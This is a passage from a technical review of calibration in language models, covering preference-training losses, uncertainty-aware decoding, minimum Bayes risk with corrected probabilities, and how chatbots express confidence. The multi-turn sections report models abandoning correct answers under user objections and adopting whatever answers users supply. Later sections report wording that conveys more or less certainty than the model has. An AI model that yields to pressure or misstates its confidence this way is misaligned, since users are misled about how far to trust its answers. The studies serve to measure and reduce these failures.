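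According to *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), DPO had "gained widespread practical adoption" by 2024. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO and SLiC in a single family of losses, and software now implements them as variants of one method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select SLiC-HF in TRL, a library for training language models, by changing one setting of the DPO trainer. The guide's formula measures likelihoods relative to the starting model, unlike the original SLiC-HF.

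### Preference training often leaves the ranking wrong

Chatbots can still rank responses poorly by likelihood, despite DPO's popularity. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often four preference-trained models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher likelihood. The models did so only 40 to 42 per cent of the time, or 53 to 54 per cent after length normalisation. Preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their total likelihood and helps explain the lower figures.

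DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model had ranked in the wrong order. If the starting model gives the rejected response a log-likelihood that is higher by g, DPO corrects the order only when its loss on that pair falls below log(1 + e^(−βg)). With β = 0.1, a gap of 2 requires a loss below 0.60, not far from the initial 0.69. A gap of 50, which could easily arise if the preferred response is much longer, requires a loss below 0.007.

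A model that ranks its candidates in the wrong order does not necessarily write worse ones. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rates rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once training had taken a model far from its starting point. Win rates are therefore poor evidence of ranking calibration.

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, returns to the model's own likelihoods:

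loss = −log σ(β × [average log P(better) − average log P(worse)] − γ)

The averages are per token, and γ is a margin. BRIO had already combined length normalisation with a margin. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO ranks held-out pairs more accurately than DPO, which ranked only about half of its training pairs correctly.

They also compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 requests and the win rate is corrected for length. Starting from the base version of Mistral-7B, SLiC-HF won 10.9 per cent of comparisons, DPO 15.1 and SimPO 21.5. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, SLiC-HF did better than DPO when both started from the instruction-tuned version, winning 18.9 per cent of comparisons to DPO's 16.3.

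SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability, which researchers also use to choose among written-out answers to multiple-choice questions. Ranking training could therefore help models choose these answers too, but researchers would still need to check how well calibrated the models' probabilities are, since preference training can make calibration worse.

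## Adjusting for uncertainty while text is being generated

Several methods change how a program picks words from a trained model's probabilities, without changing the model's weights. Most aim to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support. Fewer hallucinations are not evidence of better calibration, because the program can pick better words from probabilities that are as inaccurate as before.

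### Penalising uncertainty in beam search

Uncertainty-aware beam search, which Xiao and Wang (2021) introduced in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each partial output:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − λ × u(y | x)

Here u is the model's total uncertainty over the tokens of y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao and Wang measure uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which can be high for two reasons. The data may be noisy, in that several words would do equally well, or the model may not have learned which word is right. They separate the two with an ensemble of M models:

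noise = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

ignorance = H(p̄) − noise

where p̄ is the average of the models' predictions. Suppose three models choose among three words. If every model gives every word a probability of 1/3, noise is 1.10 and ignorance is zero. If each model gives a different word 0.98 and the others 0.01, the average is still 1/3 for every word, but noise is only 0.11 and ignorance is 0.99.

Xiao and Wang tested four designs of image captioning model, using an ensemble of five models for each. Hallucination was more common where entropy was high. In the Transformer's captions, the share of verbs that did not match the image rose from 3 per cent at the lowest entropies to 44 per cent at the highest. Uncertainty from the model's ignorance predicted hallucination better than uncertainty from noise in the data, but its correlation with hallucination was still only 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13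 to 0.30 for noise.

The table shows what the penalty did to the captions of one design.

| Penalty on | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucination (%) | Generic captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Ignorance | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Noise | 1 | 6,800 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Noise | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

A heavy penalty on noise made the model produce stock phrases such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Penalising ignorance reduced hallucination about as much and produced far fewer such phrases, but it also made the captions less informative. If the hallucination rate is a share of the objects mentioned, the strongest ignorance penalty removed about 170 wrong objects and 670 right ones.

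The price was higher when the task was to write sentences about Wikipedia tables. People judged 100 outputs at each setting.

| λ (ignorance) | BLEU | Fluent (%) | Faithful to the table (%) | Covers less than the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92 | 79 | 34 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83 | 84 | 41 |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73 | 80 | 52 |

With samples this small, the rise in faithfulness from 79 to 84 per cent could easily be chance, whereas the drop in BLEU is large. The penalty removes whatever the model is unsure of, even when it is correct. In one example, it removed the correct detail that an athlete's score came from the 2008 Olympics.

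Xiao and Wang did not measure calibration error. Their penalty changes which sentence the search picks without changing the model's probabilities, so it may improve the text but cannot improve calibration.

### Subtracting a word's probability without the article

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspect that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that are common in its training data. They use a second language model, which never sees the article, to estimate how likely each word is in any case:

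score(y_t) = log P(y_t | article, y_<t) − λ × log P(y_t | y_<t), if entropy is at least τ

Below the threshold τ, the score is the ordinary log-probability. Prior correction applies the same subtraction to answer options, but here the subtraction applies only where the summariser is uncertain.

Suppose a model summarising an article about Leeds has so far written "Police have arrested a man in". The example uses λ = 0.13 and τ = 3.56, the values the researchers chose for one of their summarisers.

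| | "London" | "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the article | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability without it | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary score | −2.12 | −2.30 |
| Score after subtraction | −1.79 | −1.61 |

If the remaining 0.78 is spread evenly over 100 other words, the entropy is 4.27, which is above the threshold. The subtraction therefore applies, and "Leeds" overtakes "London". A large λ would be risky because, at λ = 1, an irrelevant word with a probability of 0.0078 with the article and 0.0001 without it would score 4.36, ahead of "Leeds" at 3.00.

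The researchers tested the method on XSUM with BART and with a Transformer they trained themselves. FACTScore and FactCC automatically measure factual accuracy. All scores are out of 100.

| Measure | Transformer, beam search | Transformer, subtraction | BART, beam search | BART, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 25.2 | 24.9 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| FACTScore | 15.5 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| FactCC | 22.1 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |

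ROUGE barely changed, but the two measures of accuracy moved in opposite directions. Van der Poel and colleagues reasonably trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained for XSUM, but they had no human ratings to check this against. In one of their examples, about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, the Transformer with subtraction wrote that the crash "killed a couple".

They also rescored 500 reference summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The score of the first word in an unsupported passage fell by 0.55 for the Transformer and 0.13 for BART, while the scores of supported words fell by 0.35 and 0.07. The formula alone can only raise scores, so these falls presumably come from rescaling over the vocabulary. Scores fell further for the first unsupported words, as intended, but the test favours the method because the researchers had chosen λ and τ on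 the same 500 summaries, partly to make those words less likely.

The threshold is also imprecise. Average entropy was 3.11 at the first unsupported word and 2.39 at supported words in one summariser, and 4.20 and 3.81 in the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which summariser is which. Both thresholds were close to 3.6, so in the second summariser the subtraction must often have been applied to words that needed no correction.

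A follow-up, *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024), found no real benefit for BART, where AlignScore, a measure of faithfulness, rose only from 60.02 to 60.09. The paper's own version gives both models three keywords from the article, so that a word common in economic news, such as "warning", gets a larger deduction in a summary of an economic story. This raised AlignScore to 60.78 and lowered ROUGE-L from 35.90 to 35.81. Applying the subtraction at every word, rather than only at uncertain ones, gave an AlignScore of 60.57, so the uncertainty threshold contributed about 0.2 points.

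A high AlignScore is easy to get. A random sentence copied from the article scored 97.64, but its ROUGE-L was only 11.09. Chae and colleagues examined 500 of their method's summaries and classed 232 as errors. Like van der Poel and colleagues, they evaluated the generated text, not the accuracy of the model's confidence.

### How the search method affects confidence

Changing the search can also change how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested this with selective generation in *Decoding Uncertainty*. They scored each ranking of outputs by confidence against a perfect ranking, on a scale where perfect is 100 and misleading rankings can be negative.

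When Llama3-8B-RLHF translated from German to English with greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token, ranking by sequence likelihood scored 82 against COMET. The score fell to 48 with beam search and rose to 85 with contrastive search, a method that discourages repetition. On XSUM, however, likelihood was almost useless for finding unfaithful summaries, with scores of −2, 3 and −3 against AlignScore.

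Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best confidence on average. With sequence likelihood, its lead over greedy search was a point or less. For Llama 2, contrastive search is ahead in the paper's printed averages, but averaging the individual scores gives 24.5 for contrastive search and 24.6 for greedy search.

### Choosing the most certain of several replies

A chatbot can use its confidence to choose among complete replies. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, studied chatbots that receive a passage of text along with the conversation and should base their replies on it. The chatbot generates several candidates, usually five in these experiments, and a program picks the most certain one by either of two measures:

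- likelihood = average log-probability per token
- agreement = Σⱼ P(this reply and reply j support each other)

A separate language model estimates the probability that each reply supports each of the others, and a reply's agreement is the sum of these probabilities. Suppose two replies say that a museum opened in 1990 and a third says 1995. If the probability is 0.9 between the first two and 0.1 between either of them and the third, each of the first two has an agreement of 1.0 and the third has 0.2. Agreement favours the majority answer, which may be wrong.

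Wan and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 117 million to 3 billion parameters on FaithDial, a collection of conversations based on given passages. An automatic classifier labelled each reply as faithful or unfaithful to its passage. The table shows the percentage of faithful replies on FaithDial for the smallest model. Top-k and nucleus sampling draw each token at random from the more probable candidates.

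| Generation | No ranking | Ranked by likelihood | Ranked by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 66.0 | 73.9 | 71.6 |
| Top-k sampling | 83.4 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| Nucleus sampling | 91.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

Uncertainty-aware beam search scored 65.0 per cent, slightly worse than ordinary beam search. On two other datasets, it gained about a point or less.

Part of the benefit of ranking comes from undoing the damage done by random sampling. On FaithDial, ranking by likelihood raised T5's share with nucleus sampling from 87.7 to 95.3 per cent, but plain beam search reached 99.3. On one of the other datasets, the same ranking lowered T5's share from 26.4 to 23.8 per cent. The main results also cover only faithfulness, so a ranking that favoured safe, uninformative replies would look just as good.

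Across the four models, the correlation between likelihood and hallucination ranged from −0.17 to −0.27, and for agreement it ranged from −0.07 to −0.17. Confidence therefore contains some information about faithfulness. The method uses that information but does not make the confidence more accurate.

### Choosing the answer with the best expected score

Picking the reply that agrees best with the others is a form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which chooses the output with the lowest expected loss:

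choice = the a that minimises Σ_b P(b) × loss(a, b)

Here b runs over the answers that might be right. In translation, these are usually sampled translations, and a metric such as COMET gives the loss. Kumar and Sarawagi's expected BLEU is the same kind of average.

The choice is only as good as the probabilities. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, therefore correct them first. They sample 20 responses, reduce each to the answer the task needs, such as a rating from 0 to 4, and count how often each answer occurs. A map fitted on labelled examples then corrects these shares:

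corrected shares = softmax(W log p + b)

where W is a matrix and b a vector of offsets. Suppose a model rates how correct a text is, and the loss is the distance from the human rating.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Corrected share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 |

A rating of 4 has an expected loss of 0.7 under the original shares, and a rating of 3 has 0.9. Under the corrected shares, the losses are 1.1 and 0.7, so the choice changes from 4 to 3. The researchers call this 0.4 reduction in expected loss the task calibration error, meaning the extra loss from acting on uncorrected probabilities. They prove that, with a perfect map, no other rule based only on the original shares has a lower average loss.

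They tested four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B.

| Task | Measure | Greedy search | MBR, uncorrected | MBR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers (HelpSteer) | Average error | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Rating sentence similarity (STSB) | Average error | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Accuracy (%) | 80.1 | 80.1 | 89.7 |
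| Answer or abstain (SimpleQA) | Average score | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Answer or abstain (TriviaQA) | Average score | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The comparison is uneven because only the corrected version used labelled answers. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that the correction on MMLU amounts to training a small classifier on the answer shares. Using a single temperature left accuracy unchanged, as it always does.

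The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four models, including this one, abstained on every question after correction. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1/3 and an abstention 0, so these models scored 0, which is better than a negative score but leaves the user with no answers.

Here the confidence itself generally became more accurate, at least on average. Gemma-3-12B's task calibration error on MMLU fell from 4.0 to 0.0 percentage points by one estimate and from 12.9 to 1.9 by another. The first estimate is probably too low, because accuracy rose by 9.6 points and correction should not raise accuracy by more than the original error. For Gemma-3-4B, one estimate fell from 8.5 to 3.0, but the other rose from 12.4 to 14.5.

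Correcting the models' confidence did not consistently help identify which individual answers were wrong, and the researchers argue that there is no reason to expect calibration to do this. They also found that ordinary ECE was mostly unrelated to how much a model gained from correction. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence has a large ECE, but correcting the figure brings no benefit if the best choice stays the same.

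The method needs a fixed set of answers that all inputs share. It could help decide whether to withhold a summary, but not how to word one.

### Why long outputs drift and what truncation costs

For open-ended text, Cao and colleagues compare averages over whole outputs instead. They call a model entropy calibrated if

average of −log P(model's own text) = average of −log P(human text)

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss, which measures how badly it predicts what people write. This condition comes from the classifier's definition of calibration, but it uses log loss instead of whether each prediction is right or wrong, and it doesn't group predictions by confidence. It is a weak condition, because a model could meet it with too much entropy on half its prompts and too little on the rest. The condition also has no bearing on whether the text is true.

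The upward drift of entropy in long outputs may come from rare words. In a simplified model of the problem, a generator that produces a token it saw only once in training loses its way, and everything after that is close to random. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent per token, it will happen within 1,000 tokens 63 per cent of the time. The chance shrinks with the number of training tokens, m, in proportion to

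m^(1/α − 1)

where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For code, α is about 1.5, and ten times as much data would cut the chance to 46 per cent of its original value. For the stories in their tests, α is about 1.1 and the chance would fall only to 79 per cent. Measurements on real models roughly fit this pattern, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

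Programs limit the drift by discarding unlikely tokens or lowering the temperature. Suppose people choose among three words with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's probabilities match these frequencies exactly.

| Setting | Entropy | Log loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Third word discarded | 0.64 | Infinite |

Discarding the third word makes the log loss infinite because the model then gives zero probability to a word that people use one time in ten. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models, where temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered entropy but raised log loss. The text became more coherent and less varied. A suitable temperature can make average entropy equal to average log loss, which calibrates the model in this sense but makes it worse at predicting human writing. Instruction tuning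 left the largest models with too little entropy.

In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, passages with high entropy were incoherent, while those with low entropy repeated themselves or copied training text.

Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their adjustment scores each candidate token by

(1 + w) × log P(token) − w × (expected entropy of the rest of the text)

where w is a weight fitted for each position. Xiao and Wang's penalty counts the uncertainty a sentence has already accumulated, whereas this one counts the uncertainty a token would lead to. If a program could predict that future entropy accurately, the adjustment would bring entropy into line with log loss without making the log loss worse. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is about 33 million predictors.

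## Matching a chatbot's expressed confidence to its accuracy

People who talk to a chatbot see its words but not its probabilities. "It's Los Angeles" and "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles" express different levels of confidence in the same answer. Linguistic calibration ideally changes only the wording of a reply, so that the confidence it expresses matches the chance that the answer is right. Picking the most certain of several replies, by contrast, can change the answer itself.

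Mielke and colleagues published an early attempt in 2020 and a revised version in 2022. Their chatbot was far weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The design is still more relevant than the figures. One part estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and another rewrites the answer to express that level of confidence.

### Rating answers for confidence and correctness

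Mielke and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that had learned from Reddit posts and small talk. They asked it questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, without letting it look anything up. Human annotators rated each answer on two scales:

- confidence: admits not knowing, expresses doubt, or answers confidently
- correctness: absurd or irrelevant, wrong, right with false additions, or right

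The researchers put answers that ignored the question in a separate class. They then reduced correctness to right or wrong, and counted a correct answer as right even if it added something false. For example, BlenderBot was asked which city the White Stripes and Kid Rock come from. The researchers counted its answer as right because it placed Kid Rock in Detroit, the expected answer, even though it placed the White Stripes in Jacksonville, Florida.

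Annotators found confidence harder to rate than correctness. All three agreed on whether an answer was correct in 94 per cent of cases, but on its level of confidence in only 44 per cent. One reason is that BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens, so it could not stop at "I don't know" and often went on to state something else as fact.

### Predicting correctness and rewriting the answer

The predictor is a small network that uses BlenderBot's internal states for the question and the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Mielke and colleagues trained it on 50,000 questions, using a program to label each answer by whether it contained an accepted solution.

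The predictor's ECE was 0.018. This is less impressive than it sounds, because BlenderBot answered only about 5 per cent of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always estimated 5 per cent would also have an ECE close to zero by the usual formula.

Log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to what happened, is a better test here. Lower is better, and a constant prediction would score about 0.19. The full predictor scored 0.165. A version given only the question scored 0.180 and had a lower ECE, of 0.6 per cent. BERT, a separate language model given only the text, scored 0.164. Much of the predictor's success therefore came from recognising hard questions, and BlenderBot's internal states added nothing that BERT could not get from the text. These results are only weak evidence that the chatbot had any special access to the limits of its own knowledge.

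To change the wording, the researchers fine-tuned BlenderBot with control tokens, which are markers in the input that request a certain kind of output. In the first stage, they used only trivia questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly. Each question came with a token for the confidence of the original answer, and the model learned to reproduce that answer. But requesting a different level of confidence often changed the content too. When they requested confident wording, only 57 per cent of originally correct answers stayed correct.

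In the second stage, the input also contained the original answer and another token specifying whether the content should stay the same or change. This raised the share of answers that stayed correct to 88 per cent. Control over tone worked well, since annotators rated 96 per cent of the answers meant to sound confident as confident.

The finished chatbot was set to use confident wording if the predictor's probability was above 0.375, and doubtful wording otherwise. Mielke and colleagues chose this threshold to make confident answers right as often as possible, using 1,000 questions that they left out of the final test.

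### Fewer false claims and fewer confident right answers

After the change, 38.9 per cent of confident answers were right, up from 13.7 per cent. The table shows the corresponding counts for the 3,793 test questions. The numbers of right and wrong answers are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| | Original BlenderBot | With predictor and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
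| – right | 145 | 28 |
| – wrong | 917 | 44 |
| All other answers | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| – right | 37 | 165 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Confident false answers almost disappeared, as intended. But confident correct answers also fell by about four fifths, so the chatbot now expressed doubt in most of its correct answers.

The new wording was also not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confident answers were about ten times as likely to be right as the others in the original chatbot (13.7 against 1.4 per cent), and about nine times as likely in the new one (38.9 against 4.4 per cent). Most of the improvement came from using confident wording for fewer answers.

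Part of the improvement did not require a predictor. When the researchers requested doubtful wording for every question, a few answers still came out confident, and 22.2 per cent of those were right. Doubtful wording also lowered accuracy. The chatbot got 7.7 per cent of answers right when the researchers always requested confident wording, against 5.1 per cent for the calibrated chatbot, perhaps because a sentence that opens with "I'm not sure, but I do know that" can easily go off topic.

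These results all concern trivia questions. Mielke and colleagues checked that the new model still predicted its original small-talk data almost as well as before, but they did not test whether its expressions of doubt were appropriate in conversation.

### Confidence that should rise with each clue

Calibration errors at different turns of a conversation can cancel out when the turns are scored together. Suppose a chatbot always expresses a confidence of 0.7, but is right 90 per cent of the time at the first turn and 50 per cent at the second. With equal numbers of answers from each turn, the overall ECE is zero, although confidence is off by 20 percentage points at both turns. Two studies from 2026 therefore require calibration at every turn, one with a user who gives helpful clues and the other with a user who objects.

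*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations with a helpful user and adds a second requirement, that confidence should rise as information accumulates. To create the conversations, the researchers had one language model, the Hinter, give clues about a secret object or city. After each clue, another model, the Guesser, gave its best guess and indicated whether other answers were still possible. A game ended when the Guesser was right and judged its answer to be the only one left. The researchers discarded games that never met this condition, and kept 226 objects and 223 cities. They then showed these fixed conversations to other models, which only had to guess and give a confidence at each turn.

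Since the games differ in length, turn i of a game with L turns has the information level i/L. The researchers sort the turns into B bins by this level and compute

InfoECE = (1/B) Σ_b |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in bin b. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, and this makes a large difference. Suppose that halfway through the games, five right answers have a confidence of 0.2 and five wrong ones have 0.8. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so InfoECE is zero, while ordinary ECE is 80 per cent.

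For the second requirement they use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give five rises and one fall, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

The table shows results for the city game. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. For their own method, P(Sufficient), the researchers instead ask the model whether the clues so far rule out every other answer.

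| Confidence from | InfoECE (%), Llama-3.1-70B | τ, Llama-3.1-70B | InfoECE (%), Qwen2.5-72B | τ, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 65.5 | 0.17 | 67.0 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 56.9 | 0.03 | 68.9 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 57.6 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

The models guessed right less than a fifth of the time, so the first three measures were extremely overconfident. P(Sufficient) did much better, but it measures whether the clues are sufficient, not whether the guess is right. If three cities fit the clues equally well, a guess has a one in three chance of being right, while the probability that the clues are sufficient is zero. Even a perfectly accurate P(Sufficient) would therefore underestimate how often the guesses are right.

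The requirement that confidence always rise is also too strict. Suppose a model gives one city a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, and the next clue rules out the first city. Each remaining city now has a probability of one third, so a calibrated model's confidence in its best guess should fall from 0.7 to 0.33. Its confidence in the correct city need not fall in this way. The results fit this explanation. For Llama-3.1-70B in the city game, τ for agreement among repeated answers was 0.03 when measured on the current guess and 0.63 when measured on the correct city.

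Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on information or just on the length of the conversation. They replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering "Yes". Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose from 52 to 67 per cent after this, about half the rise after a real clue. Llama-3.1-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 14 to 3 per cent, which the researchers count in its favour, but the model had the same evidence as before, so its confidence should not have changed.

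### A user who objects

The other study, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns pressure from the user instead of information. Models answered factual questions in one to four words, and the user then replied with one of eight kinds of objection, from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult or a suggested alternative. The objections continued until the model changed its answer, for up to five turns. The study's measure, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE computed only on the answers given at turn T.

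Calibration mostly became much worse after a single objection. The table gives ECE, in per cent, on TriviaQA at the first and second turns. Sequence likelihood is length-normalised.

| Confidence from | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 → 26.4 | 24.1 → 33.4 | 10.2 → 15.5 |
| Stated number | 22.0 → 41.7 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 26.4 → 30.9 |
| Predictor trained on all turns together | 6.6 → 21.3 | 8.0 → 14.5 | 14.7 → 16.4 |
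| MTCal | 5.0 → 2.3 | 7.7 → 3.1 | 8.3 → 9.2 |

The models changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than they corrected wrong ones, and their confidence did not fall accordingly. In 23.7 per cent of the Llama-3.1-8B conversations where sequence likelihood rose after the objection, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

MTCal, the method in the last row, is a small network that reads the language model's internal state, much like the BlenderBot predictor. Its training targets are different. For each turn, the researchers group answers by sequence likelihood and use the accuracy of the group as the target:

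loss = average of (accuracy of the answer's group at that turn − predicted confidence)²

If 100 second-turn answers have a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 and 40 of them are right, the target is 0.4 for all 100. The predictor in the third row of the table uses the same approach but groups answers across all turns. Its second-turn error is much higher for two of the models, which shows that it matters to set separate targets for each turn.

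However, the targets do not show which answers within a group are right. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the Brier score over all turns improved only from 0.222 with sequence likelihood to 0.200 with MTCal, far less than the fall in ECE might suggest. MTCal also needs labelled examples and access to a model's internals, so it cannot run on closed commercial models.

### Using confidence to resist persuasion

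ConfChat, from the same study, uses MTCal's confidence to choose words. At each step it takes the five most probable tokens and scores each one by

score(y) = 0.4 × P(y) + 0.6 × c(y)

where c(y) is MTCal's confidence if the answer continues with token y. Suppose "Henry" has a probability of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7, and "Edward" has 0.5 and 0.3. "Henry" scores 0.54 and "Edward" 0.38, so the less probable name wins.

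From the second turn on, ConfChat adds each token's first-turn score to its current score. For example, if "Henry" scored 0.54 and "Edward" 0.38 in the first turn, and an objection changes their scores to 0.45 and 0.55, the totals are 0.99 and 0.93, so the chatbot keeps its original answer, "Henry".

ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 per cent at the first turn and kept it fairly stable under pressure from a simulated user. But adding the first-turn scores favours the original answer whether it is right or wrong. The simulated user only objected or suggested alternatives, which were always wrong for the science questions, so the test rewards keeping the original answer and does not show whether ConfChat would accept a valid correction.

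User corrections matter because a model rarely fixes its own errors. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) retested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 trivia questions that it still got wrong after a second request. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two answers, starting a new chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user supplied, and plausible wrong answers turned many of its right answers into wrong ones. Objecting without offering an alternative made its answers less stable but seldom more accurate.

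Tran also measured several kinds of confidence on the same conversations. After one further message from the user, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for sequence likelihood and stayed the same for P(True). Zhang, Li and colleagues had found that the same model's ECE for stated confidence rose. In their conversations the user always objected, whereas in Tran's the user sometimes agreed or repeated the request. A claim that conversation harms calibration should therefore specify both the measure of confidence and what the user did.

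### Whether hedging matches internal confidence

A chatbot's wording can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. Researchers call the match between wording and internal confidence faithful calibration. For example, if a model gives the same wrong date in 19 of 20 attempts and introduces it with "certainly", the wording reflects the model's internal confidence but misleads the user.

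Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure it by breaking each response into separate claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A language model rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Internal confidence is how strongly 20 further responses to the same question support the claim. The dataset score weights every level of internal confidence equally, so a model cannot do well just by being confident about easy questions.

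Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets. A model that never hedged would score about the same, since the average gap between its decisiveness and its internal confidence would be 0.5 if that confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Simple requests to express uncertainty, with the best wording for each dataset, raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62.

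MetaFaith uses prompts that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with only the hedging examples raised it to 0.68 or 0.69. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's responses 83 per cent of the time over responses to a prompt that simply asked the model to express uncertainty.

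A score of 0.75 does not prove that a model hedges more when its internal confidence is lower. If a model worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score would also be 0.75. The improvement could therefore come partly from hedging every claim moderately.

Later evidence fits that suspicion. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) computed the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This method allows for a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it does so consistently. When they added a MetaFaith-style prompt to four of the models, the phrases became less distinct from one another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread between phrases, relative to their average, fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

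Even without that prompt, a phrase's meaning changed with the subject. A phrase's average confidence on one dataset differed from GPT-5's internal confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hedge from these models is therefore some sign of lower internal confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" gives little reliable information.

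Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also express less confidence than they have internally. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on such reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89 by one measure. The model had picked up phrases of hesitation and self-correction that did not reflect actual doubt. MetaFaith's prompts made almost no difference to how faithfully the reasoning models tested expressed their confidence.

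The result also depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among repeated samples. Gani and colleagues suggest that these models may have no single internal confidence to express.

### Faithful wording and accurate wording

Methods that bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy do not necessarily make its wording more faithful to its internal confidence. In Liu, Yona and colleagues' tests on four models and four datasets, temperature scaling changed the faithfulness score by between −0.04 and +0.09. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method meant to improve calibration with accuracy, left every score below 0.30. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs wording that matches accuracy, and faithful wording helps only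 as far as the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

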